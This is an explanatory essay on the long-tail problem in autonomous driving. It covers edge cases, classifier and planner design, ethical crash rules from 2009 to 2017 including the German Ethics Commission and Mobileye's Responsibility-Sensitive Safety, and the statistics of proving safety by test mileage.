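# The long-tail problem in AI systems that must give one correct answer

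## Rare situations and the demand for one correct answer

The long tail of a task is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph that orders kinds of situation by how often they occur. A few common ones form a high peak on the left, and the rest trail off to the right in a long, low line. AI systems that learn from examples generally do well at the peak and worse in the tail, where each kind of situation supplies few examples or none. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, points to the same problem in medicine and humanoid robots, but engineers have studied it longest in self-driving cars. A car in traffic has to do something at every moment, whether or not anyone prepared it for the situation.

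Most driving is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult and unusual scenes, such as furniture on the road, a cyclist losing control or a flooded street. An automated search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those. That left 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. People wrote the search criteria in advance, so the figure may leave out unusual scenes that nobody thought to look for.

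These rare miles still matter. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares them to a lottery. Someone who studied a million tickets to learn what the American Powerball lottery pays would almost certainly miss the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million and is the reason people play. Severe crashes are also rare, but they bring large losses instead of large winnings. Rare events also add up. If ten thousand kinds of event each occur once in a hundred million miles, a fleet will meet one of them about every ten thousand miles.

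### What counts as an edge case

Engineers call a situation in the tail an edge case, but their definitions differ. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, restricts the term to a single rare but plausible value within a scenario and uses "corner case" for a combination of such values. Koopman instead defines an edge case as anything missing from, or under-represented in, the data used to train the system, however ordinary it looks to a person. Winter parkas are an edge case for a car trained only in summer. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Similarly, an edge case for a system programmed by hand is a situation the programmers did not provide for.

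Under Koopman's broad definition, any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment fault is an edge case. This stops a company from using the term as an excuse, but it also makes the term nearly circular. Calling a failure an edge case then doesn't explain its cause, so it helps to ask what exactly was unusual.

A driverless vehicle may encounter something unusual in the road, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry or a deer crossing. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The system may have no name for the thing and no record of how other drivers responded to it.

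In other cases every object is familiar but the combination is rare. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) lists known objects in unusual places, such as a tree in the middle of the street, or in unusual numbers, such as a crowd of demonstrators. Koopman gives a less conspicuous example, in which a car approaches a stop sign and a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross, if they intend to, and then drive on. If the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a system that had learned only the rule for fixed signs would stop correctly at the worker's sign and then drive into the roadworks.

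None of the clues is conclusive. The worker is probably wearing a high-visibility jacket, but people wear those elsewhere too. The construction zone may be out of sight around a corner. The pole may be resting on the road rather than beside it. If the car has a detailed, current map, it might show that there is no permanent sign there. A car could therefore recognise every object in the scene and still do the wrong thing.

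The last kind of rare situation is one nobody foresaw. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, described edge cases as "the stuff you didn't think of", which testing will not reveal because nobody writes a test for it. Marcus's example from 2023 is a driverless car that got stuck in concrete. An unforeseen situation can involve rare objects or only familiar ones. It differs from the other kinds only in that the designers had not imagined it. Once it has happened, they can record it and train the system on it, but the next unforeseen situation will be different.

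### More combinations than recordings

So many combinations are missing from the data because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of features. If 20 features of a street scene, such as rain, darkness, a hand-held sign, a child and a parked bus, can each be present or absent independently of the others, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Waymo's public collection of rare situations has 4,021 recorded segments, so it would cover less than 0.4% of these combinations even if every segment showed a different one. With 30 features, there are more than a billion combinations.

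The calculation exaggerates the difficulty in some respects. Real features are correlated, as rain and wet roads are, and most combinations require no special action. A system that has learned what rain does and what a bus does may handle a bus in the rain well even if it has never seen that combination. The difficult combinations are those like the hand-held stop sign, where two familiar things together change the right action. Nobody can identify all of these in advance, and *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats a complete list of them as impossible.

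Researchers call data out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data a model trained on. Koopman gives the example of training data that form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A damp road after rain falls between them, and the system may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters, and the training data offer no basis for a response. Koopman considers a dry road with spilled oil on it trickier. Such a road is part of ordinary driving, but it is so rare that even a large sample can easily miss it.

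Makers of driverless cars reduce their exposure to rare situations by restricting where and when the cars drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

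However, a design domain specifies the conditions a car is meant to drive in, and the training data may not cover everything that happens in those conditions. The person with the disco ball may be walking at noon, in dry weather, on a street in the middle of a robotaxi's service area. That scene is within the operational design domain but unlike anything the car has learned. A company can avoid operating its cars in snow, but it has no comparable way to prevent them from encountering strange objects.

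### How a system comes to give one answer

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a sequence of stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to find the road, the objects on it and their speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. In the newer end-to-end design, one learned model maps sensor data to a driving path without separately designed stages.

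Both designs usually contain single-answer systems. A single-answer system must give one output in each situation, and its makers train or score it against one reference answer. The reference for an object classifier is a label that a person or simulator attached to an image. The reference for a planner is often the path a driver took in a recording.

Classifiers in the perception stage choose from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist. The network computes a score s for every label and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

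p(label) = exp(s for that label) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all labels

The classifier then reports the label with the highest probability. Suppose the picture shows a mattress and the scores are 2.0 for car, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. Softmax gives car 63%, pedestrian 23% and cyclist 14%. The probabilities have to sum to one across the list, which has no label for a mattress, so the classifier reports a car. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.5, which might mean that the picture resembles nothing on the list, produce the same probabilities.

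Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that rejecting answers whose probability falls below a threshold helps only somewhat, because networks often assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Their alternative adds an "unknown" output. It compares the pattern of scores before softmax with the average pattern for each known class, and moves probability to "unknown" when the two are far apart. This worked better than a threshold, though an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class can still be accepted as that class. Most deployed object detectors still work from a fixed list of classes, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026). In the experiments of *DriveOSS* (2026), which used 52 real driving scenes, objects absent from training remained a major challenge for current systems.

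An "unknown" label also does not tell the planner what to do. A deer and a mattress may both be unknown, but hitting the deer injures an animal and hitting the mattress probably does not. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to rate each pixel of an image by whether the car can drive there and how severe a collision would be, without naming the object. On unfamiliar objects, the model identified the correct severity rank with an average recall of 69.4%, against 57.1% for the best of the conventional vision models trained on the same ratings. These ratings are more useful to the planner than an "unknown" label, but the model still gives each pixel a single answer, the highest-scoring rank.

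The planner has a similar structure. In the design that Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, set out, the planner generates many candidate paths and computes a cost for each. Part of the cost reflects the risk of hitting something. The rest covers matters such as lane boundaries, traffic lights, comfort and progress along the route. The planner then takes the path with the lowest total:

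chosen path = the candidate that minimises (collision cost + cost of rules, comfort and progress)

A planner that picks the lowest-cost path will return one even when every candidate is terrible, because minimisation only compares the candidates with each other. If a normal path has a cost of about 10 and the candidates in some strange scene have costs of 870, 900 and 940, the planner returns the path with a cost of 870. Stopping can be among the candidates, but the planner chooses it only if it has the lowest cost, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

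People often respond to a strange scene without settling on an interpretation. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something looked odd. The dog was straining against a thin cable leash, which a car passing between them would have caught. An AI system can respond similarly by abstaining, which means declining to answer, slowing down or asking for help when no answer is reliable enough. Engineers have to build in this ability and a way to detect when to use it, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the situations where they most need to abstain.

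### Why the right answer may be missing

A system may lack a reliable answer because it has not learned one, even though a good answer exists. The road worker's stop sign is an example. Almost any experienced driver knows what to do, and a car could in principle learn from recordings of drivers doing it. How much such data can help is disputed. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* argues that more data will not solve the problem and that cars need to reason from common-sense principles about things they have never encountered. Koopman also thinks there are too many edge cases to collect, but expects companies to keep relying on human helpers for a long time.

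A different difficulty arises when several answers are acceptable. If a box is lying in the lane, a driver might brake behind it or steer around it, and either can be good driving. But the usual measure of error is the distance from the one path in the recording, so a system that brakes safely where the recorded driver steered around the box is scored as making a large mistake. For this reason, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three candidate paths for each scene from 0 to 10. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) likewise supplies reference paths for several possible manoeuvres in its collection of rare scenes. More recordings of single paths would not solve the problem, because the fault is in the scoring.

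People may also disagree about which answer is right. Among the local customs a car would have to know, Koopman lists the Pittsburgh Left, in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. Some local drivers regard it as a courtesy and others as a violation of right of way. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that human responses in unusual situations may be inconsistent, but inconsistent responses don't necessarily mean that drivers disagree, because startled drivers can act differently while agreeing on what they should have done. Disagreement is clearer where interests conflict, as when a car can reduce the danger to its passengers only by increasing the danger to someone on the pavement. Recordings of what drivers did in such moments can't establish whether they were right. The car still needs one output, so somebody has to decide whether it will give the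 manufacturer's, the owner's, the regulator's or the public's answer.

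## Writing ethical rules for cars, 2009 to 2017

If somebody has to decide whose answer a car will give, they can decide early and write that answer into the software. Between 2009 and 2017, philosophers, engineers and a German government commission worked on what those instructions should be. They largely agreed that designers could state in advance how a car should act when harm threatens, though several doubted that any list of instructions would be complete.

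### Top-down machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act morally. The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen supplied much of its vocabulary in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the book describes two basic ways to build a moral machine. Designers who work top-down choose a set of ethical rules, perhaps from an established moral theory, and write a decision-making program around them. Designers who work bottom-up let the machine learn right from wrong without a theory. Wallach and Allen also describe a hybrid, in which the machine starts with rules and modifies them.

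Allen recalled in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he began with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's ethics required. Kant based morality on duties that hold regardless of consequences, an approach called deontological. Bentham judged actions by how much happiness they produce, which makes his theory consequentialist. Both theories look suited to programming, since a computer can check a list of duties and add up consequences.

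Charisi and colleagues describe one top-down program that holds a ranked list of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property. Other software labels each available action with the principles it would violate, and the program picks the action the ranking makes least unethical. The designers can inspect the ranking and check the program before anyone uses it. But the program's choice depends on the labels. If the labelling software misclassified a road worker's hand-held stop sign as a fixed one, it would label stopping briefly and then driving into the roadworks as violating no principles.

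For this reason Charisi and colleagues think explicit rules work best in limited domains, where designers can predict the circumstances of each decision. They also write that an algorithm has to specify every scenario in which an ethical decision can arise. That seems too strong, because a rule against hitting pedestrians applies even on streets no designer has seen, though it is harder to say what the rule means on each street.

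Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, applied these ideas to cars. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that even a car with perfect sensors will sometimes crash. For example, it might be waiting at a red light, surrounded by other vehicles, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. A human driver in an emergency decides on the spot, but the car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

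In Goodall's main example, which he adapted from Gary Marcus, an oncoming bus suddenly veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which works if the bus swerves back and otherwise causes a severe off-centre collision. Goodall suggested a simple way to compare the paths:

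expected harm of a path = sum over its possible outcomes of (severity × probability)

Suppose that driving off the bridge has a severity of 100 and the head-on crash a severity of 60, and that either is certain to happen if the car chooses it. Squeezing past has a 90% chance of a crash with a severity of 90, so its expected harm is 81. The car hits the bus head-on because that option has the lowest expected harm. Now suppose the bus is full, and the designer adds 50 to the severity of any collision with it. The expected harm rises to 110 for the head-on crash and 126 for squeezing past, so the car drives off the bridge. These numbers are invented, but any real program that works this way would need numbers like them. Goodall considered the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally.

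He also explained why simply minimising harm can be unfair. If a car programmed to minimise harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. This would penalise people for protecting themselves.

Goodall doubted that strict rules would do better. He gave the example of science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law would stop a car from braking hard to avoid a crash, because hard braking can give the passengers whiplash. A programmer could add an exception, but Goodall called continually adding rules "somewhat futile", since cars would keep meeting novel situations, freak accidents and new road designs.

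A companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), answered the suggestion that a car could just obey the law. If a branch blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way, a reasonable driver crosses the double yellow line, the American marking that separates opposing lanes and forbids overtaking. A car that obeyed the law strictly would wait until someone removed the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but a computer would need usable definitions of "obstruction" and "safe", and its sensor readings are never completely certain.

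Despite these doubts, Goodall proposed starting with rules. The earliest cars would follow widely accepted principles, for example that injury is preferable to death and that property damage is preferable to injury. Later cars would also learn from people's ratings of crashes and near-crashes, within limits set by the original rules. Eventually the cars would explain their decisions in ordinary language. Whenever the rules did not cover a situation, conflicted or were uncertain, the car should "brake and evade".

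That default would have to handle much of the long tail, because situations nobody foresaw are the most likely to fall outside the rules. The default is sensible, but it doesn't help the car at the red light, which has already stopped and has nowhere to go.

### Constraints and costs

Two Stanford engineers worked out how to turn such principles into steering and braking commands. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from optimal control, a method in which a controller chooses the commands that minimise a total cost. To keep a car on its intended path without jerky steering, for example, an engineer can use this cost:

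J = C1 × (sum of squared distances from the intended path) + C2 × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The weights C1 and C2 set the priorities. If the engineer raises C2, the car steers more gently and strays further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton noticed that this resembles consequentialism, since the controller weighs all the factors against each other and chooses the action with the best total. An engineer could similarly add penalties for risk to pedestrians or for breaking a traffic law.

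Gerdes and Thornton matched deontological duties to hard constraints. A planner that compares candidate paths discards every path that breaks a hard constraint, however well it scores otherwise. They preferred this treatment for collisions. An engineer could penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times more than a sharp turn of the wheel, but such unequal weights can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt commands. Forbidding the collision is simpler. Constraints and penalties of this kind are both hand-specified rules, meaning that a person wrote them into the system instead of the system learning them from data.

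The choice between them matters even in ordinary traffic. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car that stays behind a cyclist for miles because it won't edge over the double yellow line. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and the cyclist will turn off in a minute, so staying behind adds 60. Squeezing past inside the lane adds 200 because the car would come dangerously close to the cyclist. Moving over the line leaves plenty of room but carries a small risk of meeting an oncoming car. If the designer assigns 100,000 points to a head-on collision and the car calculates a 99.99% chance that the road is clear, that risk adds 0.01% of 100,000, or 10 points. The designer must also decide how to treat the line itself.

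| Candidate path | Crossing the line is forbidden | Crossing costs 20 | Crossing costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cross the line | discarded | 30 | 110 |
| Planner's choice | stay behind | cross | stay behind |

With the hard constraint, the car stays behind the cyclist even if the oncoming lane is empty. With a penalty instead, it passes if the penalty is 20 and waits if it is 100. The traffic code doesn't specify the penalty, so someone has to choose it.

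The weights also determine how sure the car must be that the road is clear. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 20, passing has a lower total penalty than waiting only when the expected collision penalty is below 40, which requires more than 99.96% confidence. Goodall pointed out that engineers would have to choose such a threshold in advance, and that it might differ for a plastic bag and a fallen pedestrian. In this example, nobody chose the threshold directly. A designer who doubled the penalty for delay to make the car wait less often would also lower the threshold to 99.9%, perhaps without noticing.

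A longer wait causes another problem. If the cyclist stays ahead for five minutes, the penalty for staying behind reaches 300. A car that may not cross the line then squeezes past within the lane, for a penalty of 200, so a rule meant to make the car safer leads to a dangerous pass. The designer can forbid close passes too, but then the car is stuck for as long as the cyclist keeps going.

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a similar case, in which an obstacle blocks the lane. With hard constraints on the lane boundaries, the car stopped and stayed stuck, blocking the traffic behind it. With softer constraints, it drove around the obstacle, using the oncoming lane or the shoulder depending on the weights. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, describes experiments with a real automated car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.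 These tests showed that engineers could put the idea into practice, but not which weights were right. A single blocked lane is also weak evidence of how one set of weights would work across thousands of unusual scenes.

Gerdes and Thornton favoured treating traffic laws as costs, because human drivers already do. They drive slightly over the speed limit, roll through stop signs and cross the centre line to get around a double-parked van. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. But a company that programs its cars to break the law for convenience has to defend that choice, and Gerdes later took a stricter position. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives avoiding a collision as the only acceptable reason for an automated car to break a traffic law. Under that rule, a car could cross the centre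 line to avoid hitting a cyclist, but not to save time.

Hard constraints can also conflict. If a car can avoid another vehicle only by crossing a line that it must never cross, no path satisfies both rules, so the planner cannot choose one. Every added constraint makes this more likely. Engineers therefore use soft constraints, which the planner obeys if some path satisfies them all and which otherwise become very large penalties. The planner can then still choose a path, and the relative size of the penalties determines which rule the car breaks.

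Gerdes and Thornton used this method to rank collisions. The car should give top priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then any other object. They deliberately left injury out of the ranking because a car can sort objects into these categories much more easily than it can predict who will be hurt. As a result, the ranking ignores how bad each collision would be. Goodall's 2016 article describes a car that must avoid pedestrians whatever the consequences. When a pedestrian appears in a two-lane tunnel and the car can't stop in time, it swerves into the path of a bus full of passengers. A strict ranking with pedestrians at the top would give the same result.

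Goodall still called the ethics of automated driving "a solvable problem". He argued that other fields had made comparable decisions reasonably, such as how to allocate donated organs, and that the public would accept an imperfect solution if it was thoughtful and defensible. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor allocating an organ knows who the patients are and has time to consult colleagues, while a car may have only a second to act and uncertain information about what is in front of it.

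### The German Ethics Commission

Engineers could now encode a ranking, but someone with public authority still had to decide which rankings were acceptable. Germany's transport minister gave this task to a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, and church and industry representatives. The commission, named the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) and led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules in June 2017.

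Its first aim was to make unavoidable accidents rare. Manufacturers should design cars to drive defensively and anticipate danger, and use every technical means, including limits on where the cars operate, to prevent dilemmas. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must put human life first and accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people.

The commission prohibited any distinction between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A car may not hit an old man to spare a child. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, justified the rule by appealing to human dignity in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM, in Munich. At the time, members of the public were making choices like the one between the old man and the child in an online survey called the Moral Machine.

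The rules on how many people a car may harm or save are less clear. The commission forbade offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. But it also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reconciled the two by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. Similarly, a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is, before the accident, in the interest of everyone, including the eventual victim. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, and they recommended further study.

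The commission declined to set any standard for true dilemmas, such as one life against another, reasoning that the right decision depends on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court that looks at the circumstances afterwards may find that the driver was not culpable. The commission did not think that programmers could turn such judgements into general instructions in advance.

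This was an unusually direct admission that some situations have no correct answer to program. Manufacturers still had a practical problem, because a car in a dilemma will do something even if nobody has written a rule for the case. What it does then depends on the penalties and constraints its software uses for ordinary driving.

The commission acknowledged that even the simpler rule of putting people before property had exceptions. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damaging the wrong installation might cut off a city's electricity and lead to injuries. The commission accepted that the rule would give the wrong answer in rare situations, but adopted it because engineers could implement it and it was likely to reduce harm in most cases.

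In August 2017, the German federal government adopted an action plan to implement the report's rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The report also contributed to the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, as Kirchmair (2023) describes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

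About two months after the German report, the driver-assistance company Mobileye, by then part of Intel, published a proposal that avoids the choice of victims. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules for a car to follow so that it never causes an accident. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express mathematically the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

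RSS rests on five rules that most drivers would regard as common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The fifth rule can override ordinary traffic law. In an example from Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must veer into the next lane, even across a lane line, provided that this would not cause another collision.

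The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be speeding up during that time, before it brakes more gently. The distance must be large enough that both cars can stop without touching:

d = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max), or zero if this is negative

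Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, and a is the maximum acceleration allowed for the rear car during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

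Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers about 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore about 43 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to about 24 metres.

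When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to respond within time t and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. In their proof, the car starts in a safe position, and each time the gap becomes too small, the required response prevents a collision until the car is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the model avoids collisions in the direction of travel.

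RSS also avoids some of the conflicts found in other rule sets. The car works out its required response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules for following never require a car to speed up. If they also required it to accelerate when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could have to speed up and brake for the car in front at the same time.

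The proof is an achievement, but it covers less than some of the publicity implied. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported Intel's claim that a car in a "Safe State" cannot cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do. Such a car can still be in an accident, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, which can do nothing to prevent one of them from hitting it. A car in a Safe State can even run into the car in front if that car brakes harder than b_max. By the model's definition, the rear car would not be to blame, because it responded properly.

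The following distance therefore depends heavily on the assumed values. A high b_max protects against cars with very good brakes, but it also lengthens the following distance. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the 43 metres in the example would become 68. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such extreme caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. On that reading, the formula still requires an ethical decision about how much risk drivers may impose on each other, which regulators would make by choosing the values.

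The minimum distance depends heavily on how hard each car can brake. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car is on dry road and can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 43 metres to about 217, with the other values unchanged. If both cars are on ice and neither can brake harder than 1 m/s², the formula gives only about 42 metres, because the front car also takes much longer to stop. Using the formula therefore requires knowing how slippery the road is under both cars.

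Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, but a car can switch to them only if it recognises the conditions. A car that does not recognise the ice will still follow at 43 metres. In the formula's worst case, if the front car then brakes to a halt on dry road, the rear car will hit it at about 18.6 metres per second, having started at 20.

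## Measuring the tail, 2016 to 2022

RSS cannot protect a car that fails to recognise ice, and nobody can list in advance everything else a car might fail to recognise. Developers therefore also drove test cars on public roads, fixed whatever went wrong and kept driving. Between 2016 and 2022, several researchers worked out how safe this could make the cars and how much safety it could prove. They concluded that driving alone would not be enough, but disagreed about why.

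### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it completes n miles without a death is

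P(no deaths in n miles) = (1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−F × n)

A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Over 100 million miles, its chance of a clean record is e^(−1.09), or about 34%, so a clean record of that length could easily be luck. Kalra and Paddock used the customary standard of 95% confidence, under which a car no safer than a human driver may have at most a 5% chance of doing so well:

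e^(−F × n) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is about three times the average distance between deaths. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5 per cent of that distance.

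If somebody dies during the test, the cars have to drive further. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, calculated the distances for a slightly higher human death rate of one per 85 million miles. The test takes 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two.

Deaths during the test are likely unless the car is much safer than a person. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. For a car that is 90% safer, the chance is 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a moderately safer car would have to drive before the difference became statistically clear:

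n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

Here H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a car that is 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred test cars more than 500 years to drive. For a car that is 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

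Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND's estimates of billions of miles, like similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, relied on a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without a bell curve. It also matters little for a 20% improvement, since a test of 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths. But it does matter for much safer cars, because the Gaussian formula gives only about 70 million miles for a car that is 90% safer. Covering that distance without a death would be weak evidence of greater safety, since a car no safer than a human driver would have a 47% chance of doing the same.

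Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rates much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Robotaxi fleets later made those distances realistic. However, Koopman, Kane and Black warned against inferring a death rate from minor crashes. Self-driving cars may crash in different ways from people, so the usual ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones may not apply to them.

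A large fleet also gathers evidence faster. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) gave the example of New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. The taxis cover three times that distance, about 400 million miles, in about five months, while the hundred test cars would need 18 years. But a company with thousands of cars in service is already exposing passengers and pedestrians to the risk it wanted to measure beforehand.

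The human benchmark is itself uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called the RAND study dated and added that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing a car's record in easy driving conditions with a human average that includes hard ones.

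### Why an update weakens the evidence

The calculation requires the chance of a death per mile to stay constant, but a company that fixes faults as it finds them keeps changing the car. Koopman, Kane and Black compare this to the aerospace practice of "fly-fix-fly". A repair can introduce a new fault, so a company with no evidence except mileage would have to start counting miles from zero again after each repair. It also can't disregard the failures whose causes it has fixed, because then no number of failures would count against the car.

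If the hundred test cars receive new software every week, each version drives about 420,000 miles. If nobody dies that week, the formula shows with 95% confidence only that the new version causes fewer than about three deaths per 420,000 miles, a limit about 650 times the human rate.

Starting from zero after an update is usually too pessimistic, because most updates probably change little. A version that shares nearly all of its software with the previous one is likely to share most of its safety record. But engineers have to justify that assumption from what they know about the change, since the old mileage contains no information about it. Koopman, Kane and Black think it is especially hard to show that a repair fixed the real cause when the repair is retraining a learned system. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman described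 a company whose cars have driven 300 million miles without a death. If it made a change yesterday that left them one-tenth as safe as a human driver, the record would look the same.

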